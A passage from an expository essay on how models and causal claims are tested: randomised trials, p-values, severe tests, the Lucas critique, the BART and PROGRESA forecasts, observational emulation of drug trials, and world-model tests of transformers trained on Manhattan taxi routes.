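The right-hand side is the average effect of the nitrogen across all N fields, so D is an unbiased estimate of it. The proof assumes that farmers obey the lottery and that fertiliser on one field doesn't affect the harvest on the next, but it needs no assumptions about soil or how nitrogen works.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one trial, as the four fields show. The standard error measures the typical size of this error and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of fields. If harvests have a standard deviation of one tonne, a trial with 1,000 fields in each group has a standard error of about 0.045 tonnes. This is easily small enough to choose between formulas A and B, whose predictions for the extra nitrogen differ by 1.5 tonnes.

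### Eight cups of tea

In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher, who pioneered randomised trials in farming, explained the logic of testing with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. An experimenter prepares four cups of each kind and serves them in random order. She knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four with the milk in first.

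The null hypothesis is the claim that the test could lead us to reject, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that she can't taste the difference. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, and the random order makes each of them equally likely to be the right one. If the null hypothesis is true, her chance of a perfect score is 1 in 70, or 1.4 percent. This is the p-value of a perfect score. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. The probability that the null hypothesis is true, which people often confuse with the p-value, also depends on how likely the hypothesis was before the test. Someone who was almost certain beforehand that nobody has this ability could reasonably still attribute a perfect score to luck.

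Suppose she gets three of the four right. There are 16 ways to do this and one way to get all four right, so the p-value is 17/70, or 24 percent. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 5 percent, so she fails, even if her palate is good but imperfect. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true, and eight cups give little power to detect an imperfect palate. If extra nitrogen really adds 0.6 tonnes and a trial has a standard error of 0.3, the trial will give a p-value below 5 percent only about half the time. With four times as many fields, it will do so 98 percent of the time.

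Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect is only weak evidence for any particular model, because it supports every model that predicts an effect in the right direction. A better test could show the model's own prediction to be wrong.

### Why a good fit to old data is a weak test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that one observation can refute a universal law, although no number of observations can prove it. He concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that it earns credit by surviving attempts to refute it. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and their result could have contradicted Einstein's prediction.

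The philosopher Deborah Mayo made this more precise with the idea of a severe test, which a claim would very probably fail if it were false. On Mayo's account, data that agree with a claim count as evidence for it only if that agreement would have been unlikely had the claim been false.

A model's fit to the data used to build it usually doesn't show that its assumptions are true. If its makers adjust the parameters until the model fits, and change the equations when it doesn't, the final version will fit whether or not its assumptions are true. The economists Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, say that this practice is common in their field, so a good fit is useful but usually not compelling evidence. Held-out data from the same population can reveal that a model has merely memorised its data, but they can't distinguish formula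 A from formula B.

Flexible models make the problem worse. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, considered whole classes of models, such as all the functions that one neural network could compute with different parameters. They asked when n data points can show that every model in the class is wrong, in the sense that none would predict the whole population without error. If no model in the class fits even the n points perfectly, the data can show this. But suppose the class always contains a model that perfectly fits N points, where N is much larger than n². Take any test that wrongly condemns a class at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the population is like. Its probability of condemning this class is at most:

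0.05 + n²/(2N)

With 1,000 data points and a class of models that can fit 100 million, the test will reject the class at most 5.5 percent of the time, however bad the models are. A test that rejected classes at random 5 percent of the time would do almost as well.

To see why, suppose we draw 100 million cases from the population and treat that list as a complete world. Some model in the class fits the list perfectly, so the class contains a correct model of that world. A random sample of 1,000 cases from the list looks like a sample from the real population unless the same case turns up twice, which has a probability of about 0.5 percent. No test based on such a sample can reliably reject the class in the real world without also rejecting it in the imaginary one.

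The limit applies to tests that make no assumptions about the population, and making some assumptions may allow a better test. Müller and colleagues also note that the error of a single fitted model is easy to estimate from held-out data. So when a network fails a test, its makers can often claim that it would have passed with other parameters, and it may never be possible to refute that claim with data. But an experiment can refute the prediction of a network whose parameters are fixed.

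### Put the experiment where the models disagree

Suppose two models fit past data equally well, but one predicts that a treatment will have an effect of 5 and the other predicts 0. A randomised trial then finds an effect of 4.5, with a standard error of 1. If errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of a result x when the true effect is μ is proportional to exp(−(x−μ)²/2). The first model missed by 0.5 and the second by 4.5, so the ratio of their likelihoods is:

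exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−4.5²/2) = exp(10.125 − 0.125) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

Someone who had thought the second model was 1,000 times as likely as the first should now think the first is about 22 times as likely as the second.

If the models had predicted 5 and 4.8, the same trial would have favoured the second by a factor of only 1.08. To expect as much evidence from a gap of 0.2 as from a gap of 5, we would need a standard error 25 times smaller, and so 625 times as many participants. Finding another experiment for which the models' predictions differ more would usually cost much less. Khanzadeh and colleagues chose their interventions on networks this way, and other algorithms can choose experiments in laboratories.

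A likelihood ratio compares the models only with each other. If the trial had found an effect of −20, the ratio would have favoured the model that predicted 0 by a factor of more than e¹¹², even though that prediction would have been 20 standard errors from the result. It therefore makes sense to also check how far each prediction is from the result.

### When people react to the change

New policies are a natural place to look for disagreement, because people may change their behaviour in response to them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that success at short-term economic forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Economists fitted the parameters of the large economic models of the time to past data. To evaluate a policy, they changed the policy variables and kept the parameters fixed. But the parameters summarised people's decisions,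 which depended partly on what people expected the government to do.

One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. In a theory by Milton Friedman, people spend a fixed share of the income they expect in the long run. Suppose this share is 90 percent, and three quarters of the variation in people's incomes is temporary. An economist who plots spending against income will find that an extra dollar of income goes with only about 23 cents of extra spending (0.9 × 1/4), and this figure may give good forecasts for years. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut, and people believe it is permanent, they will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. The economist's estimate was correct for the old data but is much too low for the tax cut.

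This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was aimed mainly at the idea, implied by the models of the time, that governments could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas concluded that simulations with such models could, in principle, provide no useful information about the effects of different policies. That seems too strong for policies that people hardly react to. Researchers should measure how far the parameters shift in each case.

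Many economists responded by modelling the decisions themselves, in terms of preferences and constraints that they hoped would stay the same under a new policy. An experiment can test whether they succeeded. Researchers fit the model without data from people who have experienced the policy, use it to predict the policy's effect, and compare the prediction with the effect measured in a trial.

### A forecast for a railway

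One of the best-known early tests of this kind had no random assignment. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002), he recalls that most planners used "gravity models", which treat traffic between two zones like attraction between two masses. These models were hard to apply to a new form of transport.

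McFadden's team modelled the choices of individual commuters instead. Each way of getting to work has a score V, which is a weighted sum of its cost, its travel time, the walking it requires and other features. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

The sum is over all the options open to that commuter. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) tested a version with weights estimated from 771 commuters who travelled by car or bus before BART opened. Train then calculated scores for BART from features such as its travel times, and added BART to the options.

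McFadden reports that the team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. The official forecast had been about 15 percent. But he adds that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

Train's results show how much this mattered:

| BART's share of work trips | Predicted | Actual |
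|---|---|---|
| All ways of getting to the station | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Leaving out BART with walking | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model predicted that 7.5 percent of commuters would walk to a BART station and take the train. Only 0.6 percent did, or four people in the sample. Train then removed those four people from the sample, dropped walking to BART from everyone's options, and recalculated the shares. McFadden's figures for driving alone, carpools, buses and BART match these recalculated shares. So the famous near-perfect forecast leaves out the part that failed, and Train made the adjustment after seeing how people had travelled. The full prediction for BART was still closer than the official one, but it was nearly twice the actual share. There was also no control group, since nobody could observe the same region without BART.

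Todd and Wolpin describe a similar test with a company's pension plan. In 1982 the company offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted models to data from before the offer. They found that a model that assumed workers plan ahead predicted the offer's effect better than a standard statistical model.

### A forecast for a school subsidy

In 1997 the Mexican government began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive the programme and used the other 186 as controls. Payments in the first group began in 1998 and came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

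Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before the payments began. In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children will go to school, do paid work (from the age of 12) or stay at home. They weigh immediate benefits against those they expect later.

None of these families had received a school subsidy, so the records contained no direct evidence of what effect one would have. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and these earnings varied with the child's age and sex and the distance to the nearest city. A payment of 100 pesos for attending school reduces the cost of schooling by 100 pesos, much as a 100-peso drop in the child's wage would. The model could therefore predict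 the effect of a subsidy from how families had responded to differences in wages.

For girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages about to receive payments, the model predicted that the subsidy would raise school attendance by 10.1 percentage points. The measured effect was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the comparison used. For boys, the model predicted an effect about as large, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These figures are from the 2003 working paper, and a later version appeared as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

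The success with girls is impressive for a model fitted without any data on subsidies, but the test was not very precise. The treated group had only 223 girls of that age, so their attendance rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between their rate and the control group's has a larger one. The experiment could have shown that a predicted effect of 25 points was wrong, but it would have had trouble distinguishing an effect of 10 points from one of 5. The poor result for boys may also be partly due to chance. The comparison used only families without land, and when Todd and Wolpin added families with land, the measured effects for boys were about as large as those for girls.

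*The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin's (2020) survey of this research, describes a simpler model by Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias, in which parents decide about each child separately and don't plan for later years. This model also gave reliable forecasts for PROGRESA, and for a similar programme in Ecuador. Predicting PROGRESA's effect on attendance therefore doesn't show that families plan ahead in the way Todd and Wolpin assumed.

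Sometimes it makes more sense to hold out the control group. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a trial in rural India, where 60 of 120 schools paid teachers according to their attendance and used cameras with tamper-proof clocks to check it. The cameras might have changed how teachers behaved, and data from schools without cameras couldn't show whether they had. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan fitted their model to the teachers with cameras and used it to predict the control group's attendance. Two versions of the model predicted it about equally well.

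Holding out half of an experiment leaves the model with less data to learn from. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, point out that an ideal Bayesian, who updates probabilities correctly on all the evidence, would never do it. They justify it on the grounds that real modellers who can see all the data may tailor their models to fit. In their numerical example, a policymaker did best by withholding half of the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the control group.

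### What a failed prediction refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these must be false, but logic doesn't determine which.

For example, Train considered several explanations for the failed BART prediction. One was the formula for P(i), which implies that a new option takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one. This is implausible if train passengers come mostly from buses. But two models without this property still overestimated total use of public transport by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original, so the formula didn't seem to be the main cause. Another explanation was that walking to BART had some drawback that walking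 to a bus did not, and data from after BART opened supported this.

Train also suspected errors in the data. To calculate walking times for 1975, researchers had started from a computer model of the bus network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet, but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The average walking time to the bus before BART was 1.78 times the average calculated for after it opened, although the real bus network had hardly changed.

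So the theory of how people choose could be sound even though its prediction failed. Someone can always find an excuse like this, so a good one needs consequences that we can check. If the calculated walks to bus stops were too short, the model should overestimate bus use, which it did, and the error should shrink with correct walking times. Train reported that researchers were working out those times by hand to repeat the test.

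The likelihood ratio of 22,000 also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the trial worked as planned. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone botched it, for instance by mixing up the groups, and that a botched trial is equally likely to give any result between −10 and 10. The ratio then falls to about 680. This is still strong evidence, but a second, independent trial would now add more than enlarging the first.

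### What a successful prediction supports

Researchers who run enough tests will find some successes by luck. If they test 20 useless treatments independently, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.25 percent for each of the 20 tests, the chance of any false positive is at most 5 percent. The lower threshold also reduces power, so real effects are easier to miss.

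A correction works only if readers know how many tests researchers ran. With preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods of analysis before they see the results. For a fitted model, they would also publish the final parameters and the prediction, so that nobody could try 20 versions and report only the closest. Todd and Wolpin didn't fit their model to data from after the payments began, but researchers, including Todd, had already published work on the experiment, so Todd and Wolpin had to rely on their own discipline to keep what was known from influencing the model. Their poor predictions for boys suggest that they didn't tune the model to match the results, but a forecast published before the payments began would have removed the doubt.

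Even an honest success supports some claims much better than others. The earlier trial found an effect of 4.5 with a standard error of 1. If the true effect were 2 or less, a result this high would occur at most 0.6 percent of the time, so the trial was a severe test of the claim that the effect is greater than 2. But if the true effect were 4, a result of 4.5 or more would occur 31 percent of the time, so the trial is weak evidence that the effect is greater than 4. The trial also measured only the average effect, for the people and place it studied.

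Todd and Wolpin used their model to predict the effects of policies that the Mexican government had not tried. One was to stop the payments for the early grades, which almost all children attend anyway, and raise the later ones by 43 percent. The model predicted that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. Another was a bonus of 30,000 pesos for each child who finished ninth grade. The model predicted that this would cost about 50 percent more than the original programme and add less schooling on average. The experiment supports the first prediction better than the second, because the first policy still pays families for attendance each year. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that a bonus works only if families plan years ahead, and the experiment was not a severe test of whether families do.

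## When can causal inference replace an experiment?

Mexico's government could choose villages by lottery, but nobody can ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, and many ethical trials are too slow or expensive. In these cases, researchers try to work out the effect of an intervention from records of what people did without an experiment. This requires assumptions as well as records. Identification means showing that the records and assumptions together determine the effect.

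A well-known study of kidney stones is a good example. Surgeons removed the stones either by open surgery (treatment A) or through a small puncture in the skin (treatment B). Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the numbers of successes:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
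| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better with small stones and with large ones, yet B did better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because 75 percent of A's patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23 percent of B's.

We want to know what share of patients would recover if everyone got A, or if everyone got B. Let do(x) stand for giving everyone treatment x, let y be success, and let z be the size of the stone. Averaging over sizes gives:

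P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Choosing a treatment doesn't change how big the stone already was, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z), the share of all patients with stones of that size. Now suppose that, among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of treatment had nothing to do with their prospects. Then the patients who actually got x show what would happen to all of them, and P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). This gives the adjustment formula:

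P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Of the 700 patients, 51 percent had small stones and 49 percent had large ones, so:

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9%

After adjustment, A is better by 5.4 percentage points. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so even this difference could be luck.

The formula requires no unmeasured confounding, so z must include every confounder. It also requires overlap, meaning that some patients in every group got each treatment. The wheat region lacks overlap because no field with a soil score of 4 ever got 90 kilograms of nitrogen, so P(y | x, z) has no value to put in the formula for that case. We can check the records for overlap, but we can't rule out unmeasured confounding from records alone, for the reasons behind the causal hierarchy theorem.

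### The same numbers with different arrows

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the kidney-stone study, stone size has arrows to treatment and success, and treatment has an arrow to success.

Now suppose that A and B are drugs, that doctors choose between them by tossing a coin and measure the stones a month later, and that the table comes out the same. Fewer of B's patients have large stones because B shrinks stones, so there is an arrow from treatment to size. If we compare only patients whose stones ended up the same size, we leave out this benefit. The unadjusted rates of 83 and 78 percent are now the right ones, and the adjustment formula would lead us to choose the wrong drug. The derivation fails where it replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z), because that step assumes treatment doesn't affect size, and we can't check that assumption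 from the table alone.

In real cases, it can be unclear whether to split the data by a variable. Bonovas and Piovani also give data from eight Dutch hospitals, where 3.3 percent of patients who got preventive antibiotics developed a urinary infection, compared with 4.6 percent of those who didn't. When researchers split the hospitals into those with low and high infection rates, patients who got antibiotics had more infections in both groups. Bonovas and Piovani therefore treat the hospital as a confounder. But antibiotics may affect a hospital's infection rate, in which case the split hides some of their benefit.

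Some evidence supports them. Patients without antibiotics had an infection rate of only 0.7 percent in the low-rate hospitals and 6.5 percent in the others, so the hospitals probably did differ in other ways. However, the adjustment formula then implies that 7.3 percent of patients would get an infection with antibiotics and 3.5 percent without, and it's hard to believe that antibiotics double the risk. More likely, doctors gave them to the patients most at risk, which would be unmeasured confounding within each group of hospitals.

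### Natural experiments

Sometimes chance assigns a treatment roughly as an experimenter would have. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s to learn how the size of a prize affects later earnings. The winners of large and small prizes still differed somewhat beforehand, probably because some people buy more tickets and some don't answer surveys.

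An accident can also help when it only partly determines the treatment. Suppose a strike at a fertiliser depot leaves its customers with 10 kilograms less nitrogen per hectare than other farmers with similar soil, and their harvests are 0.2 tonnes lower on average. We can then divide 0.2 by 10, without measuring the soil in each field, to get an effect of 0.02 tonnes per kilogram, the figure in formula A.

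The strike is an instrumental variable. It changes the treatment, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. This last condition would fail if the depot also sold pesticide. If nitrogen helps some fields more than others, the method estimates the average effect only for fields where the strike changed the amount of nitrogen.

### Ways to attack the assumptions

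Researchers can't prove that they have measured every confounder, but they can look for signs that they haven't. One way is to estimate the treatment's effect on a placebo outcome, which the treatment can't have influenced. For example, nitrogen that farmers add this year can't affect last year's harvest. If the method finds an effect anyway, the treated fields must have differed from the others in some way that the adjustment missed.

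Negative controls extend this to outcomes that come after the treatment but shouldn't be affected by it. A drug that prevents blood clots shouldn't prevent pneumonia, so if its users seem to get less pneumonia, they were probably healthier to begin with. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hidden confounder may affect clots but not pneumonia.

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose fitness raises the chance of successful kidney-stone treatment by d under either treatment, and that among patients with stones of the same size, the share who are fit is higher by p under A than under B. Fitness then adds d × p to A's apparent advantage. If fitness raises the success rate by 20 points, the share of fit patients would have to be 27 points higher under A to account for the whole 5.4-point advantage,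 and surgeons could judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

### The job-training test

The best way to test these methods is to try them where a trial has already measured the effect. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which had offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts and school dropouts. The programme assigned people at random, and in LaLonde's sample it raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

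LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to do. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reports that the standard methods of the time often implied that training had greatly reduced earnings, and that their estimates varied widely. A model's fit to the data gave little indication of whether its estimate was near the truth. LaLonde also tried models that relied on variables assumed to affect who joined the training but not what they earned. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the truth but still scattered and imprecise.

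A lack of overlap was part of the problem. In 1975 the men in the programme earned about $3,000 on average, while the men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba addressed this with propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, and adjusting for it alone is enough if there is no unmeasured confounding. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the trial's effect was $1,794. After they discarded survey men unlike anyone in the programme, their estimates came close to that figure, and they concluded the methods could work.

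Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, some of which use machine learning to estimate propensity scores and earnings. In the larger survey, men who hadn't trained earned $8,497 more than those who had. The nine methods that adjusted for the men's characteristics all estimated that training raised earnings, and several came near the true benefit. When Imbens and Xu kept only men who had close counterparts in the other group, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the trial's figure for the men who remained.

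The results from the other survey were less encouraging. The adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, they agreed better with one another, but all were negative, while the trial's figure for the remaining men was $306. With only 80 trainees left, that gap could be due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, where 1974 earnings are missing, modern methods also gave estimates similar to one another, but most were negative and wrong.

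Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The trial data gave an effect near zero, as they should. With either survey, every method found a large negative effect, and trimming didn't remove it. For this test they had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the failure might only mean that those earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis adjusts for. It might also mean that the trainees differed from the survey respondents in ways that nobody recorded, such as perseverance. Without the trial data, a researcher couldn't tell which explanation was right, and would have had no good reason to trust the estimates that turned out to be right.

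The average estimate was accurate despite errors in the estimates for different kinds of trainee. Using the larger survey, Imbens and Xu estimated that these effects ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. Trimming brought the two sets of estimates much closer together.

Most of the change in forty years, then, has been in estimation. A flexible fitted model can compute the terms in the adjustment formula well where there is overlap, and the choice between good methods matters less than it used to. But ten methods that adjust for the same ten characteristics will all miss the same hidden confounder. Some studies have good evidence against such a confounder. The lottery study had six years of earnings from before each win, and its placebo tests strongly supported the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

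### Thirty-two drug trials

Regulators would like to know when they can rely on health insurers' records, which cover millions of patients. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funded the project, called RCT-DUPLICATE. For each trial, they wrote a protocol that imitated its patients, drugs and outcomes as closely as the records allowed, and registered it before comparing outcomes between the drugs. They then matched people who had started one drug with similar people who had started another, aiming for balance on more than 100 characteristics.

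They compared most results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that an event, such as a heart attack, happens at a 20 percent lower rate with the drug than with the alternative. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. The unadjusted insurance records gave 0.57, which greatly overstated the drug's benefit, and matching brought this to 0.82.

Matching was less successful for SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of another diabetes drug. The trial found a ratio of 1.00, or no effect, while the records gave 0.65 before matching and 0.81 after it. Insurance records contain no patients on placebo, so the researchers compared the new drug with a much cheaper old one. They expected this comparison to be biased, because income may affect both who gets an expensive drug and who stays healthy, and the records contain little information about income.

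Other disagreements may have little to do with confounding. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for a chronic lung disease, found a ratio of 0.85, but the insurance study found 1.13, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance treatment when they were assigned a new one, which may have caused flare-ups. Doctors rarely require this in ordinary practice, so the two studies may have measured different effects.

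Across all the trials, the correlation between the trial results and the insurance estimates was 0.82, and 66 percent of the insurance estimates fell inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers judged they had imitated closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Slides from an April 2026 presentation, Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, give nearly the same correlations, 0.80 overall and 0.94 for the close imitations. More worryingly, removing one or two outlying trials could move the overall correlation anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

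The researchers also split the imitations into close and loose ones after the results were in. The split is sensible and based on features such as whether treatment began in hospital, where insurance records don't show which drugs patients took. But it needed testing on studies the researchers hadn't seen.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, applied the same criteria to 106 pairs of trials and imitations. The correlation between their results was only 0.58 overall, but 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. This supports the rule, though 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. Researchers in this field also usually know the trial's result before they start, and only about a third of the studies in the review had a public protocol.

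Forecasts avoid that problem. Wang and Schneeweiss made predictions for seven trials that were still running. Six have since produced results, and four of those six predictions fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The most impressive was for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes pill, where the unadjusted records gave 0.54, the adjusted prediction was 0.85, and the trial's result was 0.86. The prediction for GRADE, another diabetes trial, missed, at 1.01 against a result of 0.79. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE, a trial of blood thinners, also missed, at 0.67 against a result of 0.44, even though the researchers had classed their imitation of that trial as close.

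They also checked 35 control outcomes, for which doctors already knew roughly what to expect. The insurance studies gave the expected answer 83 percent of the time. But these checks were poor predictors of whether the main results would match the trials. Of the six studies with a failed check, five still agreed well with their trials. The imitation of SAVOR-TIMI passed its check but got the main result wrong.

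### Why a cancer registry looks worse

In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2020), Kumar, Guss and colleagues tried to reproduce 141 cancer trials with the National Cancer Database, an American registry. They concluded that such research often gives results that disagree with trials. Yet on one measure, their figures are much like those from RCT-DUPLICATE:

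| Study | Pairs | Estimates inside the trial's interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, all | 32 | 66% | 0.82 |
| Wang and Schneeweiss, close imitations | 16 | 88% | 0.93 |
| Kumar and colleagues, unadjusted | 141 | 56% | 0.17 |
| Kumar and colleagues, adjusted by regression | 141 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Kumar and colleagues, adjusted by propensity score | 141 | 64% | 0.25 |

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often an exact repeat of a trial would agree with the original. If someone repeated a trial exactly, with the same number of patients, the new estimate would fall inside the original 95 percent confidence interval only about 83 percent of the time, because both estimates contain random error. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE, two trials of the same blood thinner with nearly identical designs, found hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12.

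Small trials also have wide confidence intervals. The cancer trials had a median of 396 patients. If half the patients in a trial of that size died and the hazard ratio was 1, the interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, and a registry estimate that was badly off could still fall inside it. LEADER's interval ran only from 0.78 to 0.97. So 70 percent agreement with the cancer trials is probably less impressive than 66 percent with the drug trials.

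The two projects differ more clearly in their correlations. Random error in small trials would lower the correlation even if the registry were perfect, but probably not this far. If the true effects (on a logarithmic scale) varied about as much as the random error in a trial of that size, the correlation with a perfect registry would still be about 0.7.

Missing information is a likely reason for the rest. The registry doesn't record smoking, body mass index or how well patients cope with daily life, all of which may affect both their treatment and their survival. It also doesn't record which chemotherapy drug they got. Also, 102 of the 141 trials tested whether to add a treatment, such as chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors may well reserve extra treatment for patients strong enough to bear it. Most of the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE, by contrast, compared one drug with another, and people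 who start either of two similar drugs tend to be more alike.

The projects also chose their trials differently. Wang and Schneeweiss kept only those where the records covered the main confounders and matching could balance them. Kumar and colleagues started from all the trials cited in treatment guidelines and kept those that the registry could represent at least roughly. RCT-DUPLICATE therefore shows what careful researchers can achieve with questions that suit their data, while the registry study better indicates what happens when people use a convenient dataset for whatever question they have. Kumar and colleagues found no feature of a trial that predicted whether the registry results would match it.

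I would trust an observational study in place of a trial mainly when it compares similar treatments, the reasons for choosing between them are recorded, and the same data and methods have already reproduced the result of a related trial.

Wang and Schneeweiss propose a procedure based on that last condition. Researchers first reproduce a finished trial, then use the same data and methods for a related question, such as the same drug in a different group of patients, and correct the new estimate by the error found in the first step. They also calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The correction assumes that the error is about the same for both questions, which nobody can test without running the second trial. Wang and Schneeweiss tried this on semaglutide, a diabetes drug, going from a trial of injections to a trial of pills. Two standard ways of adjusting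 for patients' characteristics implied small corrections in opposite directions.

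## How do AI models do in worlds whose rules are fully known?

Researchers can test a neural network in a world they built themselves, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, where they know every state and every rule for getting from one state to the next. They can compare the network's predictions with what the rules allow, even in situations that never came up in training. Researchers who check an insurance study of a drug against a large trial can't measure the study's error as exactly, because the trial only estimates the drug's true effect. Keyon Vafa, who led two of the best-known studies of neural networks in constructed worlds, hopes to provide a test bed for comparing models and training methods, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. These worlds are small and tidy, so the results may not carry over to language or video.

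### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, northeast, east". They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without giving them the map. They trained one on the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers, another on the routes that became shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks.

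The networks seemed to perform very well at first. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, meaning a street led that way from the current intersection. The shortest-route network found a shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of starts and destinations.

Legal next moves are weak evidence, though, that a model keeps track of the board. In one variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without checking whether it is full, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. To find out whether a program keeps track of the board, we have to look at longer sequences of moves.

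Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 percent, and it fails the test if it accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, and some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network gets right, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

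| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network seemed to follow. They fed 6,400 of its routes into a program that used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the program produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

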